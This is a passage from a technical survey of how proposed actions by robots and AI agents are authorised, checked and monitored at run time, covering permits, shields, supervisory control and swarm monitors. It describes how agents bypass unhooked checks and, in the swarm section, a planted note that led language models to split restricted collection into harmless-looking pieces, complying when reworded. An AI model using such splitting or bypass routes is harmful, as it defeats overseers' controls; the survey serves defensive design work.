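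The guarantee covers the system's record of the world. In a firm's accounts, changing the record may be the whole effect, so the check and the effect happen together. In the hospital, the record can assign the corridor to A several seconds before A moves, and a cleaner who doesn't consult the record could enter in the meantime. Handling one proposal at a time also makes every agent wait for the slowest check. When a proposal goes to a person, the proofs rely on all activity stopping until that person decides.

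Robots can also send requests to each other. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one robot carries a package, another opens a secured door and a third inspects the destination. The carrier may have the right to ask the second robot to open the door, but the second robot is not obliged to do so. It checks its own policy, who is asking and for what task, then accepts, defers, negotiates or rejects the request. The right to ask, the right to execute and the right to override another robot's schedule are separate permissions in this design.

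These rights do not pass along a chain. If the carrier may ask the door robot for help, and the door robot may ask the inspector, that does not give the carrier the right to ask the inspector. Otherwise a robot with few rights could use the rights of a more trusted one. But checking each link separately can miss a bad combination, such as a package of controlled drugs and a door to a public area. Qin and colleagues therefore also require the whole task to satisfy rules that someone must write for the fleet.

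### Complete mediation and its limit

All of these checks depend on complete mediation, since an agent that can act without requesting authorisation bypasses them. To achieve this, Fatmi suggests giving agents no standing credentials. The system issues a credential only with a permit and only for the approved action, so the resource rejects any other action.

In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did all 10,000 attempts through different client software. These results are hard to reconcile with the coverage of 0.9993 that Fatmi reports for normal operation. Coverage is defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permission, so taken literally, 7 in every 10,000 attempts executed without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced by the test program, but does not explain why those requests would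 have executed.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state the limit more plainly in *OpenAgentFlow*: actions that do not pass through their system's hooks are not checked. The system covers agents that act through screens, programming interfaces and other tools. Its hooks sit in the software that carries out each kind of action and send a description of the action to a shared check.

A missing hook can also make the check fail at another hook. In the paper's example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The system can stop the email because it recorded the payroll figures when the accounting agent read them and detects them in the report. If the accounting agent had read the same figures from a shared folder without a hook, the system would have no record of them and the email would look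 ordinary.

On 1,220 cases drawn from AgentDojo, the system caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. These figures measure only how well it judges the actions that reach it. The number that would bypass it in a real company depends on how thoroughly engineers have placed the hooks.

Robots also have bypasses, such as a manual joystick or a recovery routine that reverses the robot out of a jam. A gate close to the motors catches more of these than a gate higher up, but it receives wheel speeds, so it cannot apply a rule about corridor 3 unless it also receives the robot's position. Designers can put a simple gate at the motors that blocks any movement without a valid permission, and use a check higher up to decide which movements to allow.

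### Binding, expiry and revocation

A permission should work only for the action that the authoriser approved. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol through which AI agents would operate laboratory instruments. It sorts operations into four safety classes, and hazardous or irreversible ones require a token from a human operator. The token is valid for one task and contains a hash of that task's parameters. If an operator approves heating a sample to 80 °C and the agent asks for 180 °C, the hashes differ and the token is invalid. LAP is a design specification that nobody has yet implemented or tested. Its protection also depends on which parameters are hashed. If they do not identify the sample, an agent could heat a different one to 80 °C.

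An agent might also use a valid permission twice. Fatmi prevents this by marking an action's hash as used. When 64 processes sent a million copies of one request, the action never executed more than once. But two genuine orders for the same goods look like one order sent twice, so the policy has to mark such orders as repeatable, or the form needs a distinguishing field, such as an order number.

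Fatmi's permissions can also carry an expiry time, after which the authoriser must check the action again. Setting a short time makes it less likely that circumstances have changed since the last check, but increases the number of requests. Revocation cancels a permission before it expires, and designs differ on what happens to an action already under way. In Qin and colleagues' design, revocation takes effect at the next request, so a robot finishes a task it has already begun.

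*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot navigation system in which a language model plans, a faster model drives and a monitor checks for hazards. At most one process at a time has motion authority, meaning permission to move the robot. The language model takes 3 to 19 seconds per decision, while the driving model takes 0.5 to 1 second per step. If the monitor detects a hazard while the robot is moving, the system withdraws motion authority immediately, without waiting for the language model.

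After an emergency stop, the language model planner may still be working from what the robot saw before it stopped. Its late answer cannot restart the robot, because movement can resume only with fresh information and new authorisation. A counter is one simple way to enforce this rule. Suppose the counter is at 7 when the planner starts work, and the emergency stop raises it to 8. The planner's command is still marked 7 when it arrives, so the controller discards it.

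Immediate revocation is the better default for moving robots, because otherwise a robot could continue through a closed ward until its task ended. But what a robot does after losing permission must depend on where it is. If it is halfway along the corridor, it should usually drive out, since stopping would block everyone else.

### A state change between check and execution

A permission can be wrong even if it passes every test. Suppose robot A is 6 metres from the corridor when the dispatch server gives it permission to enter that expires after 10 seconds. At 1.2 metres per second, A will reach the entrance after 5 seconds. If A needs 0.95 metres to stop, as in Or's example, the gate must make its final check after about 4.2 seconds.

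After 3 seconds, a cleaner closes the corridor in the dispatch system. At 4.2 seconds, the gate finds a permission that names the right robot and corridor, has not expired and has not been used, so it lets A through and A drives into the closed corridor.

Version numbers solve this case. The server gives the corridor's state a number, say 41, and writes it into A's permission. Closing the corridor changes the number to 42, so the gate finds a mismatch and holds A at the entrance. Fatmi uses a similar method, in which each permission contains the policy version and a hash of the state. In tests, none of 50,000 attempts to use an outdated policy version succeeded. The gate needs the current number for comparison, and the number should cover only the state that matters for this permission. If it covered the whole hospital, any robot's movement would invalidate every permission.

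Now suppose the cleaner closes the corridor after 4.5 seconds. A has passed its final check and is 0.6 metres from the entrance. Even if A receives the closure message instantly, it travels 0.30 metres before it reacts and 0.45 metres while braking, so it stops 0.15 metres inside. To prevent this, the server would have to lock the corridor when it gives A permission and make the closure wait until A has left.

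A lock can remain in place after the robot that holds it breaks down. Zhu and colleagues use reservation leases, which give one user exclusive access to an instrument for a limited time. A lease on a corridor, however, can expire while the robot is still inside. If A breaks down there and its lease runs out, the server might treat the corridor as free and send B in. The server should therefore wait for a sensor to confirm that the corridor is empty before it grants another lease. Even then, the lock binds only those who use the system, so a cleaner could still leave a bucket in the corridor.

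Fatmi concedes that removing such races would require locking the state of the whole system, which would force agents to wait for one another. A smaller lock is often enough. In Fatmi's design, spending totals change only after an order has gone through, so the authoriser could permit both of Sterling's proposals against the same $100,000. Comparing hashes at the gate stops the second order if the first has already finished, but not if both pass the gate at the same time. Mohammadi's ledger avoids the problem by reserving the money when it approves an order.

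### Single actions or whole missions

An authoriser could approve each action as it comes up or approve a whole plan in advance. Fatmi treats the single action as the unit of authorisation and argues that validating a plan cannot replace authorisation, because validation happens before any effect occurs. This is a good reason to check again at the moment of action, since an agent may depart from an approved plan and the world may change while the agent carries it out.

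The argument for looking further ahead is that a series of individually acceptable actions can ruin the task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) considers a car that must pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. A faulty planner might tell it to take a clear, safe road that skips a checkpoint. For each command, the paper's monitor predicts the next few steps and accepts the command only if every predicted state is safe on the road and leaves the mission possible. Otherwise the car follows its lane and slows down.

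They ran each method 108 times in a driving simulator with faults inserted into the planner's commands.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a restricted area | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, road safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Prediction, road safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
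| Prediction, road safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The margins of error on mission success are about nine percentage points either way, so the improvement from 44% to 73% is clear. Checking mission rules against the current state detected many faults but did not increase mission success, because it usually reacted too late. Predicting one step ahead gave 52% success, four steps gave 72%, and eight steps added almost nothing. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy in place of the rule-based planner, success rose from 28% to 75%.

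The comparison favours the mission monitor because the inserted faults were ones it checks for: skipping checkpoints, entering restricted areas and wasting fuel. The road-safety methods had no information about the mission, so they could not have detected these faults. The experiment shows that a road-safety check does not cover mission failures, but it does not show how often planners make such mistakes. It involved only one simulated car.

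When there were no faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These rates are uncertain because the test's mission success figures are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback activated but was not enough, and in 24 of them the car also broke a road-safety limit. Late or missing detection played a part in only 9. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in lane, which does not take it back to a missed checkpoint. An authoriser that refuses commands to protect the mission therefore needs a planner that can find another route, and should send that planner the reason for each refusal.

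Tsai and Hariri's monitor still decides on one command at a time. A predictable forecast could serve as a rule in Fatmi's decision function, so the two approaches are compatible. That leaves designers to choose how much of the future to consider when judging an action, and how much of it to reserve.

Reserving ahead can also prevent deadlock in a group. Suppose robot A is in the corridor and needs the lift at the far end, while robot B is in the lift and needs the corridor. Both permissions were justified and the robots haven't collided, but neither can continue. If the authoriser considers both routes in advance, it can give A the corridor and the lift together and keep B out of the lift until A has passed. The drawback is that the lift stands idle while A drives along the corridor. A sensible compromise is to reserve in advance only places where robots could block each other, and to check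 every entry again at the gate.

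## One authoriser for the whole group

An authoriser needs information about both robots and both places to reserve the corridor and the lift together. The most direct arrangement is a single authoriser, such as the hospital's dispatch server, that receives every proposal and tracks the whole group. Engineers can compute its decisions in advance, as a list of what it allows in each state, or have it compute each one when a proposal arrives.

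### Supervisory control theory

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham developed supervisory control theory, the main theory of computing answers in advance. It treats a system as producing a sequence of events. A supervisor can prevent some events, called controllable, but not others, called uncontrollable. The supervisor follows the sequence so far and disables some of the controllable events that could come next, but it cannot make any event happen.

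An imaginary line crosses the floor 0.95 metres before each entrance to the hospital corridor, the stopping distance in Or's example. Each robot can cross its line, enter the corridor and leave it. Crossing is controllable because the gate in the motor software can hold a robot at the line. Entering is uncontrollable because a robot that has crossed can no longer stop in time. Leaving is also uncontrollable because the supervisor does not determine when a robot reaches the far end.

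The rule is that both robots must never be inside at once. Suppose A crosses its line, B crosses its line, and A enters. Nobody has broken the rule yet, but B may enter before A leaves, and the supervisor can do nothing about it. Let L be the set of event sequences that the robots can produce, K the set that the supervisor allows (including the beginnings of every allowed sequence), and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if:

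for every s in K and every u in Σᵤ, if su is in L, then su is in K

Here su means the sequence s followed by the event u. An uncontrollable event must never turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. The rule "never both inside" fails this test, but "never both past the line" passes because, while A is past its line, the only uncontrollable events are A entering and A leaving, and the rule allows both.

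"Never both past the line" is also the least restrictive rule that works here. A least restrictive rule always exists because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. If an uncontrollable event can follow a sequence in either set, the extended sequence is also in that set, and therefore in the union. The union of all controllable sets that obey the original rule is thus the largest such set, though it may be empty. A supervisor that allows exactly this set is maximally permissive. In the corridor, it lets either robot go first and leaves the choice to the planners.

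A supervisor can enforce its rule and still leave the robots stuck. In the deadlock between the corridor and the lift, for example, a rule of one robot per place disables both moves. In the theory, this is called blocking: the robots have reached a state from which they cannot finish. To prevent it, the designer marks the states that count as finished, such as both deliveries made, and an algorithm removes every state from which the robots cannot reach one. An uncontrollable event may still lead from a remaining state to a removed one, so the algorithm checks for both problems repeatedly until nothing changes. For the corridor and the lift, the resulting supervisor has the same effect as reserving both places together.

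A non-blocking supervisor guarantees only that finishing remains possible. Because the supervisor cannot force events, A could make one delivery after another while B waits at the line all day.

### Supervising high-level actions first

A supervisor for a real fleet would have to handle thousands of small movements. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) shows how to build such a supervisor using a simpler model. Each high-level action corresponds to a short program of detailed actions, and the designer first finds the supervisor for the high-level actions alone.

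Their example is a shipment travelling from a warehouse to a café. At the detailed level, the agent chooses individual roads, unloads the shipment and collects a signature. At the high level, it chooses routes and makes the delivery. The customer must receive and sign for the shipment, and an express shipment must never be delayed. Bad weather and road maintenance are uncontrollable events that can each cause a delay at one location. The supervisor must therefore disable the road to that location, although driving along it breaks no rule.

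The high-level supervisor can settle this by excluding the route through the risky location. It keeps another route, whose last stretch has two possible roads, one of them open only at night. When the shipment reaches that stretch, the supervisor can check which roads are available, and permit both at night, without reconsidering the rest of the journey.

This works only if the high-level model matches the detailed one on what the supervisor can prevent. In the hospital, the high-level action "A uses corridor 3" would cover crossing the line, entering and leaving. If the high-level model treated this action as preventable at any moment, the supervisor might try to cancel it when A was already past the line. Banihashemi and colleagues state conditions that rule out such mismatches, and prove that under these conditions, refining the high-level supervisor gives the same maximally permissive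 result as working with the detailed actions from the start. The supervisor can also refine each high-level action in turn during operation.

The framework concerns one agent, but designers could apply it to a fleet by treating all the robots' actions as those of a single agent. The high-level model would then have to include every place where the robots can get in each other's way. If the model included corridors but not the space in front of the lift, the high-level rule could not cover collisions there, and refinement would not add them to the rule.

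### Computing a table of permitted joint actions

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces every action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. It is computed from that rule and a model. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) built a shield for groups of agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents try unsafe actions to find out what happens, and a penalty for collisions teaches them only after they have collided. A central shield checks the joint action before it takes effect.

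The method has five steps.

1. **Model.** The designer lists the joint states of the group and the states that each joint action can lead to.
2. **Safety rule.** The designer writes the rule in a formal language, and software translates it into a small machine that tracks whether the group has broken it. Combining this machine with the model gives the full set of states.
3. **Removal.** Let W₀ be all the states in which the rule is unbroken. Each pass then keeps only the states that have a safe way forward: W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = {g in Wₖ : some joint action leads from g only to states in Wₖ}. The passes stop when one of them removes nothing.
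4. **Table.** For each remaining state, the software lists the joint actions that lead only to other remaining states.
5. **Use.** At each step, the shield lets a listed joint action through and replaces any other with a listed one.

For the corridor, suppose time advances in steps of 0.4 seconds. At 1.2 metres per second, a robot takes about two steps to get from the line to the entrance. Each robot is in one of four states: waiting, two steps away, one step away or inside. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 joint states. A waiting robot can wait or go, but once past the line it keeps moving. A robot inside may have left by the next step, in which case it counts as waiting again.

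| Pass | Joint states removed | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both inside | 15 |
| 1 | Both one step away; one robot one step away and the other inside | 12 |
| 2 | Both two steps away; one robot two steps away and the other one step away or inside | 7 |
| 3 | None | 7 |

The first pass removes states in which a collision could happen at the next step, and the second removes states that could lead to those states. The seven remaining states form a short table.

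| Joint state | Permitted joint actions |
|---|---|
| Both waiting | Both wait; A goes and B waits; A waits and B goes |
| A past the line or inside, B waiting | A continues and B waits |
| B past the line or inside, A waiting | B continues and A waits |

This matches the supervisor's rule that only one robot may be past the line at a time. But when both robots propose to go, a supervisor would disable one crossing once the other had happened, whereas the shield has to replace the joint action with another. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require the replacement to change as few agents' actions as possible.

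In their example, a blue agent stands directly to the left of an orange one, and each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine joint actions cause a collision. If blue stays and orange moves left, the shield makes orange stay and gives it a penalty of −1. But if there is room, moving blue left would also prevent the collision and change only one agent's action. Requiring the shield to change few actions therefore doesn't determine which agent gives way, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule may also decide which agent is penalised.

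The model can be much simpler than the world. For example, before sending robots on a rescue mission, engineers could build the model from low-resolution satellite images. These images may show where the robots could get into danger but lack the detail needed to plan a route. The guarantee covers only the dangers that the images show.

The 2021 experiments used six problems in grid worlds and a simulated navigation task, with two learning algorithms. The central shield kept the agents safe throughout learning without making the learned behaviour worse. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues knew of no earlier method for learning in groups under safety constraints. The groups were small. One algorithm could handle only two agents, and the other could handle more than four.

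The main obstacle to larger groups is the size of the table. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while ten such agents have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. The number of joint states also multiplies, reaching 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 in the corridor model with ten robots and four positions each. The same paper shows that splitting the work among several smaller shields reduces the computing resources needed.

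Only 31 of those million states remain after the removal. In one, all ten robots wait. In each of the other thirty, one robot is in one of the other three positions and the rest wait. The table is still equivalent to the rule "one robot past the line at a time", which an engineer could have written without computing anything. Automatic synthesis is more useful where the safe rule is hard to guess, but robots in such places tend to interact in many ways, which also makes the model harder to simplify.

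### Checking a stored way out

An authoriser can avoid the table by checking only the joint action the group proposes. It must still ensure that the action does not lead somewhere the group cannot escape from. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues do this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* by always keeping an escape plan stored. In the original Simplex architecture, engineers must prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. In their version, both the main and backup controllers may be faulty, and only the decision module and its model need to be correct.

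At each step, the system does the following.

1. The main controller proposes a command for the whole group.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and ends in safe behaviour, such as stopping.
3. The decision module predicts what the sequence would do. It accepts the sequence only if every state along the way is safe, and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one.
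4. The group carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module deletes that command. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.

Suppose the stored sequence for the hospital robots is "both brake and stay still". A's controller proposes moving forward while B is in the corridor. The backup controller adds braking after that move, and the prediction shows A stopping before the entrance, so the module accepts the sequence. A few steps later, the same proposal would take A past the line, and braking afterwards could not keep it out. The module rejects the sequence, and A carries out the next stored command, to brake.

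The group starts with a safe sequence of commands in storage, and the module only ever replaces it with another safe one. After the group carries out the first command of a safe sequence, the remaining commands are safe from the new state. This proves that the group always has a safe command to follow, whatever either controller proposes. If a prediction takes too long, the module rejects the new sequence and uses the stored one.

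This proof would also hold for a module that rejected everything, so Sheikhi and colleagues prove a second result about permissiveness. The main controller stays in charge at every step if its commands always leave a safe sequence available, the backup controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Practical controllers will sometimes fail to meet these conditions. If the main controller loses control, it takes over again as soon as the module accepts a new sequence.

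In one case study, neural networks fly 15 simulated F-16s from points around a circle to the other side. Two aircraft collide without the check, but with it all 15 cross while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like traffic on a roundabout. Fifteen aircraft form 105 pairs, so checking separation at one predicted moment takes 105 distance calculations. A full table would have to cover about 30 billion joint actions in every state, even if each aircraft had only five possible commands.

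The hard part is showing that a sequence stays safe forever. In a second case study, with ground robots, the module checks that every pair of robots stays far enough apart throughout the sequence and that the straight paths along their final directions do not cross. Taken literally, the test of final directions would accept two robots approaching each other on parallel paths that are too close together, so it needs a further condition on distance. It would also reject robots that never meet because they reach the point where their paths cross at different times.

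Rejecting a command can also disrupt the whole group, since one robot's bad command may send every robot to the backup plan. Sheikhi and colleagues reduce this disruption by blending commands from the two controllers when the result is safe.

### Checking a language model's proposals

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tests a central check on two real robots, a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. A server guides both using the four-legged robot's camera. One model describes the scene, and software turns the description into obstacles and areas of clear floor. A language model, which cannot send commands to the motors, then proposes one of five actions: proceed, avoid an obstacle and proceed, replan, hold or stop.

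A separate program calculates each robot's reachable tube, which is the area that the robot could occupy over the next 1.5 seconds, allowing for imprecise movement. It then applies three tests:

- The tube must not touch an obstacle, after the program has enlarged every obstacle to allow for the robot's size, errors in position and perception, and delay.
- The tube must stay inside the area of clear floor.
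- The two robots' tubes must not overlap.

If all three tests pass, the server sends the command. If only the clear-floor test fails, the robot holds its position while the planner finds another path. If a tube touches an obstacle or the other robot's tube, the robot stops or holds. Each command has an expiry time, and a robot discards any command that arrives after it. If the camera image and the robots' reported positions come from different moments, the server orders a hold before it queries the language model.

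The tests took place in an indoor laboratory, with and without a person walking through, and covered 1,953 decisions over 65.1 seconds. The program checked nine possible paths for each decision, or 17,577 in all. The tests show that the check can run about 30 times a second on live data, but a minute of slow driving gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

Approval covers only the next 1.5 seconds, whereas Black-Box Simplex requires a sequence that is safe indefinitely. Checking 1.5 seconds ahead may be enough for slow robots. The robot in Or's example can stop in one second, so it stays within the area the program has already checked. A fast drone might need more than 1.5 seconds to stop.

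The overlap test compares everywhere A might be during the 1.5 seconds with everywhere B might be, so it refuses a plan in which A clears a junction just before B arrives. When the tubes overlap, both robots fail the test and stop, which is safe but does not decide which should go first. If the planner keeps making the same proposal, they will stay stopped. The check also uses the same scene model as the planner, a problem much like the stale map in Or's example. If the model shows a glass door as open floor, both the planner and the check will accept a path through it.

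### Monitoring a surveillance swarm at three levels

Some group rules concern what the members have done over a whole mission, so predicting their next movements is not enough to check these rules. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor for each vehicle, one for each squad and one for the mission.

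In the simulation, three drones and a ground vehicle survey an area. They need approval to collect a complete set of information about a protected site. An adversary plants a note telling the vehicles to divide the work. One collects coordinates, and the others collect images, details of communications equipment and access routes. Each action is within that vehicle's limits. Real language models produced this division of labour after reading the note. In a separate study, the strongest models refused the instruction when it was stated openly but complied when it was reworded or split into harmless-looking pieces.

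The mission monitor combines the vehicles' reports and applies three rules about complete sets of information, total radio emissions and entry to a sensitive zone. It found all three violations. The individual monitors found none because, by design, they have no rules about the group. In a variant that limits total transmissions, four vehicles sent 300 bytes each, under their individual limit of 500, but the total of 1,200 exceeded the swarm's limit of 900. Dividing the same total between two vehicles would have broken the individual limit.

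The more informative results concern missing reports. Reports are numbered, so a gap reveals a lost one, and a clock at the base shows when a vehicle has stopped reporting. If evidence is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "no violation". The researchers ran the attack once with a lost report and once with a jammed vehicle. Across the two runs, a central monitor without these safeguards wrongly reported "no violation" for three of the six violations. The full system detected three and marked the other three as unknown. In 500 randomised missions with one lost report each, the simpler monitor missed a real violation every time, while the full system never did.

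A silent vehicle may just have a poor connection, so a short time limit can cause false alarms. With a limit of 2 seconds, the monitor raised about 2.9 false alarms per mission. A limit of 5 seconds cut this to about 0.5. A limit of 10 seconds eliminated false alarms but delayed jamming detection to about 9 seconds.

The monitors only report the verdict to a commander and name the vehicles involved, after the swarm has collected the last piece. To use the same rules for authorisation, each vehicle would have to ask before collecting, so that the authoriser could refuse the fourth piece. It would also have to treat "unknown" as a refusal. An adversary who jammed one vehicle could then stop the others from collecting anything covered by the rule, which is safer than a false all-clear but may be what the adversary wanted.

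### Guarded Swarms

The designs so far don't specify how a person's approval fits in or what happens if the software is compromised. Guarded Swarms, a proposed architecture for drones and ground vehicles, addresses both by separating interpretation, mission authorisation and hardware limits. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes it with a coastal surveillance example.

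Software agents interpret the sensor data. One may label a radar track a possible drone, and another may label a radio signal a likely drone link. Each label becomes a token with a source, a confidence level, a time and an expiry period. A coordination layer combines the tokens by fixed rules. If the radar and radio tokens arrive close enough together, they produce a "candidate target" token. A camera sighting within the permitted time turns that token into a "confirmed threat".

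The rule that releases an interception requires both a confirmed threat and an authorisation token from a human supervisor. If the supervisor withholds the token, no vehicle receives orders and the threat assessment remains on record for later review. If the camera sighting arrives too late, the layer never confirms the threat, and the supervisor has nothing to authorise. Conflicting labels, such as "possible drone" and "likely civilian traffic", also stop the process and remain visible to the supervisor.

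Once a mission has been released, an analogue circuit on each vehicle sits between the controller and the motors. It can limit thrust, react to excessive tilt or nearby obstacles, and shut the vehicle down if it overheats or loses a radio guard signal. Each protection can act alone and does not depend on the vehicle's software, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot use it to switch the protections off.

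Each circuit monitors only its own vehicle. A proximity sensor may prevent a collision, but no circuit can detect that the swarm is attacking the wrong target or has entered a prohibited area. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) acknowledge in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* that if one vehicle's circuit forces it to abandon its part of a mission, the others continue with theirs. The group may then be carrying out a plan that nobody would have authorised without the missing member. The paper leaves to future work a signal that would make the swarm reconsider the plan.

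The same paper proposes moving the authorisation and timing rules from ordinary software to programmable chips. The chips would hold only short tokens, and the detailed information behind them would stay in software. This should make the timing predictable and the authorisation step harder to bypass, but it makes the rules harder to change when vehicles join or leave.

Testing has barely begun. The coastal example exists only on paper, with no measurements or large-scale hardware tests, and the proposal for programmable chips has no complete prototype. Borghoff and colleagues claim that the architecture prevents unauthorised missions from forming. This follows from its rules if engineers implement them correctly and nobody can forge a token. Nobody knows how often the architecture would stop justified missions.

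### Bottleneck and single point of failure

A central authoriser has the advantage of applying rules about the group directly. Because it tracks both robots, it can refuse A entry to the corridor while B is inside, without the robots having to negotiate. It can also permit every safe joint action, whereas separate permissions must rule some out in advance.

The usual objection to a single authoriser is that all proposals must go through it. Borghoff and colleagues report that an earlier system for supervising drones, which kept its records on a blockchain, had bottlenecks and single points of failure because its coordination was centralised.

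For simple rules, computing speed is seldom the limit. At Fatmi's median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision, an authoriser that handled proposals one at a time could make about 450 decisions a second. Ten robots each submitting ten proposals a second would use less than a quarter of that capacity. Kekatos and colleagues' mission monitor evaluated a simulated swarm of 1,000 vehicles in 1.2 milliseconds. Predicting motion takes more computation, and human approval is far slower. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds per case can decide only 120 cases an hour.

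Failure is the more serious problem. A server that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year, and a hospital whose robots fail closed would have no corridor deliveries during those hours. A standby server shortens the interruption, but it could lose contact with the main server and take over while the main server is still running. One server could then admit A to the corridor while the other admits B. An attacker who controls the server could also admit both deliberately.

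Robots also need something safe to do when they lose contact with the server. The server could send each robot its part of the stored sequence from Black-Box Simplex. That sequence has already passed the check, but it is safe only if every robot follows it. If robot A loses its connection and starts its part while robot B keeps receiving new commands, the two may collide. To prevent this, the server should approve a new command for B only if it would also be safe alongside the last sequence that A is known to have received.

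## Dividing the check among the agents

If the hospital's dispatch server goes down, the robots could do the checking themselves. Each would decide whether to enter the corridor based on its own sensor readings and the messages it received, and these separate decisions would still have to keep two robots from being inside at the same time. A divided check has to make up for the loss of the server's knowledge of the whole group, partly with messages and partly with guarantees that the designers fix in advance.

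### What each robot must be able to tell

Supervisory control theory has an exact condition for when this can work. Suppose there are several supervisors, each of which observes only some events and can disable only some. An event can happen only if none of the supervisors that control it disables it. The designers want the supervisors, without consulting one another, to allow exactly the set of sequences K that a central supervisor would allow. K must be controllable, as before, and it must also be co-observable:

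for every s in K and every controllable event c, if sc is in L but not in K, then some supervisor that can disable c finds c forbidden after every sequence in K that looks to it the same as s

In other words, whenever an event must be disabled, at least one supervisor able to disable it can tell.

In the corridor, let c be "A crosses its line", which only the gate in A's motor software can disable. c is allowed while B is still waiting and forbidden once B has crossed its own line. If A's sensors do not reach the far end, A cannot tell these two situations apart, so K is not co-observable. Better software on A cannot fix this. A must either stay out permanently or enter and sometimes meet B.

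The designers could give A the missing information through a camera at the far end or a message from B. The condition does not require A itself to have this information, so they could also let something that already has it stop A. For example, a door at A's end could close when a ceiling camera detects B.

The theory assumes that events happen one at a time and that each observation arrives instantly. If B's message takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, both robots can cross their lines in the meantime. To prevent that, B would have to announce its crossing beforehand and wait for A's reply, which would turn the two separate checks back into a joint one.

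If the robots cannot get the information, the designers have to use a smaller K. Separate permissions always form a product set, so the designers must choose which safe joint actions to exclude. Methods for splitting a shield differ mainly in how they make this choice.

### One shield for each place

The factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the check by location. In a row of six cells, for example, one shield could monitor cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. Each shield checks the joint action of the agents in its cells. For an agent to move from cell 4 to cell 3, the second shield must allow it to leave and the first must allow it to enter. If another agent is staying in cell 3, the first shield blocks the entry, and a coordination step then cancels the departure, so the agent stays in cell 4.

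The second shield must therefore allow for the possibility that the agent does not leave. It keeps all other agents out of cell 4 until the agent has left, so two agents moving one behind the other cannot cross the border at the same time, as they could under a central shield. The method also relies on a default action that is always safe, here "stay". For the hospital robots, the border would have to be a full stopping distance before the place it protects, like the lines at the corridor.

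ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield on four maps with two learning agents, giving each factored shield a three-by-three block of cells.

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Steps, central | Steps, factored | Reward, central | Reward, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 7.03 | 7.31 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 12.08 | 13.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 28.38 | 29.96 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
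| SUNY | 0.30 | 11.97 | 14.02 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

Like the central shield, the factored shields prevented all collisions. They usually added a step or two, which the researchers attribute to delays when agents change shields. On the MIT map, though, the extra steps account for less than two of the 36 points lost, because an ordinary move loses only one point. Something else, such as the 10-point penalty for bumping into a wall, must account for the rest.

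The researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. They used factored shields to run two navigation tasks with four agents, and no agents collided in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents had an average of 207 collisions in the first task and 14,419 in the second. The unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones in the second task.

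The benefit of factored shields depends on agents staying spread out. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that these shields bring no significant gain unless very few agents ever interact. If ten robots gather in front of the lift, the shield for that area has to check the actions of all ten together, as a central shield would. Someone also has to draw the borders between areas, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did by hand.

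### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues give each agent its own shield, which uses only what that agent observes and needs no messages during operation. Their example is a line of cars where each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It brakes, coasts or accelerates every second.

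A car in the middle cannot have such a shield on its own, because the car behind might ram it. In this model a crash stops both cars, and the rammed car can then no longer keep its distance from the car in front. Letting the middle car observe the car behind would not help, because it still could not prevent the crash.

The solution starts with the rearmost car. It has no car behind it, so without relying on any other car, it can guarantee never to hit the one in front. The next car's shield can then rely on that guarantee, and so on up the line. Before computing each shield, the software removes from the model every behaviour that the earlier guarantees exclude. Each guarantee depends only on earlier ones, so the reasoning is not circular.

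All the following cars face the same problem, so they can all use the same shield. The researchers computed it in 6.5 seconds and used it for a line of ten cars. They also tried to compute a central shield for three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% done. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the divided one took 3 seconds.

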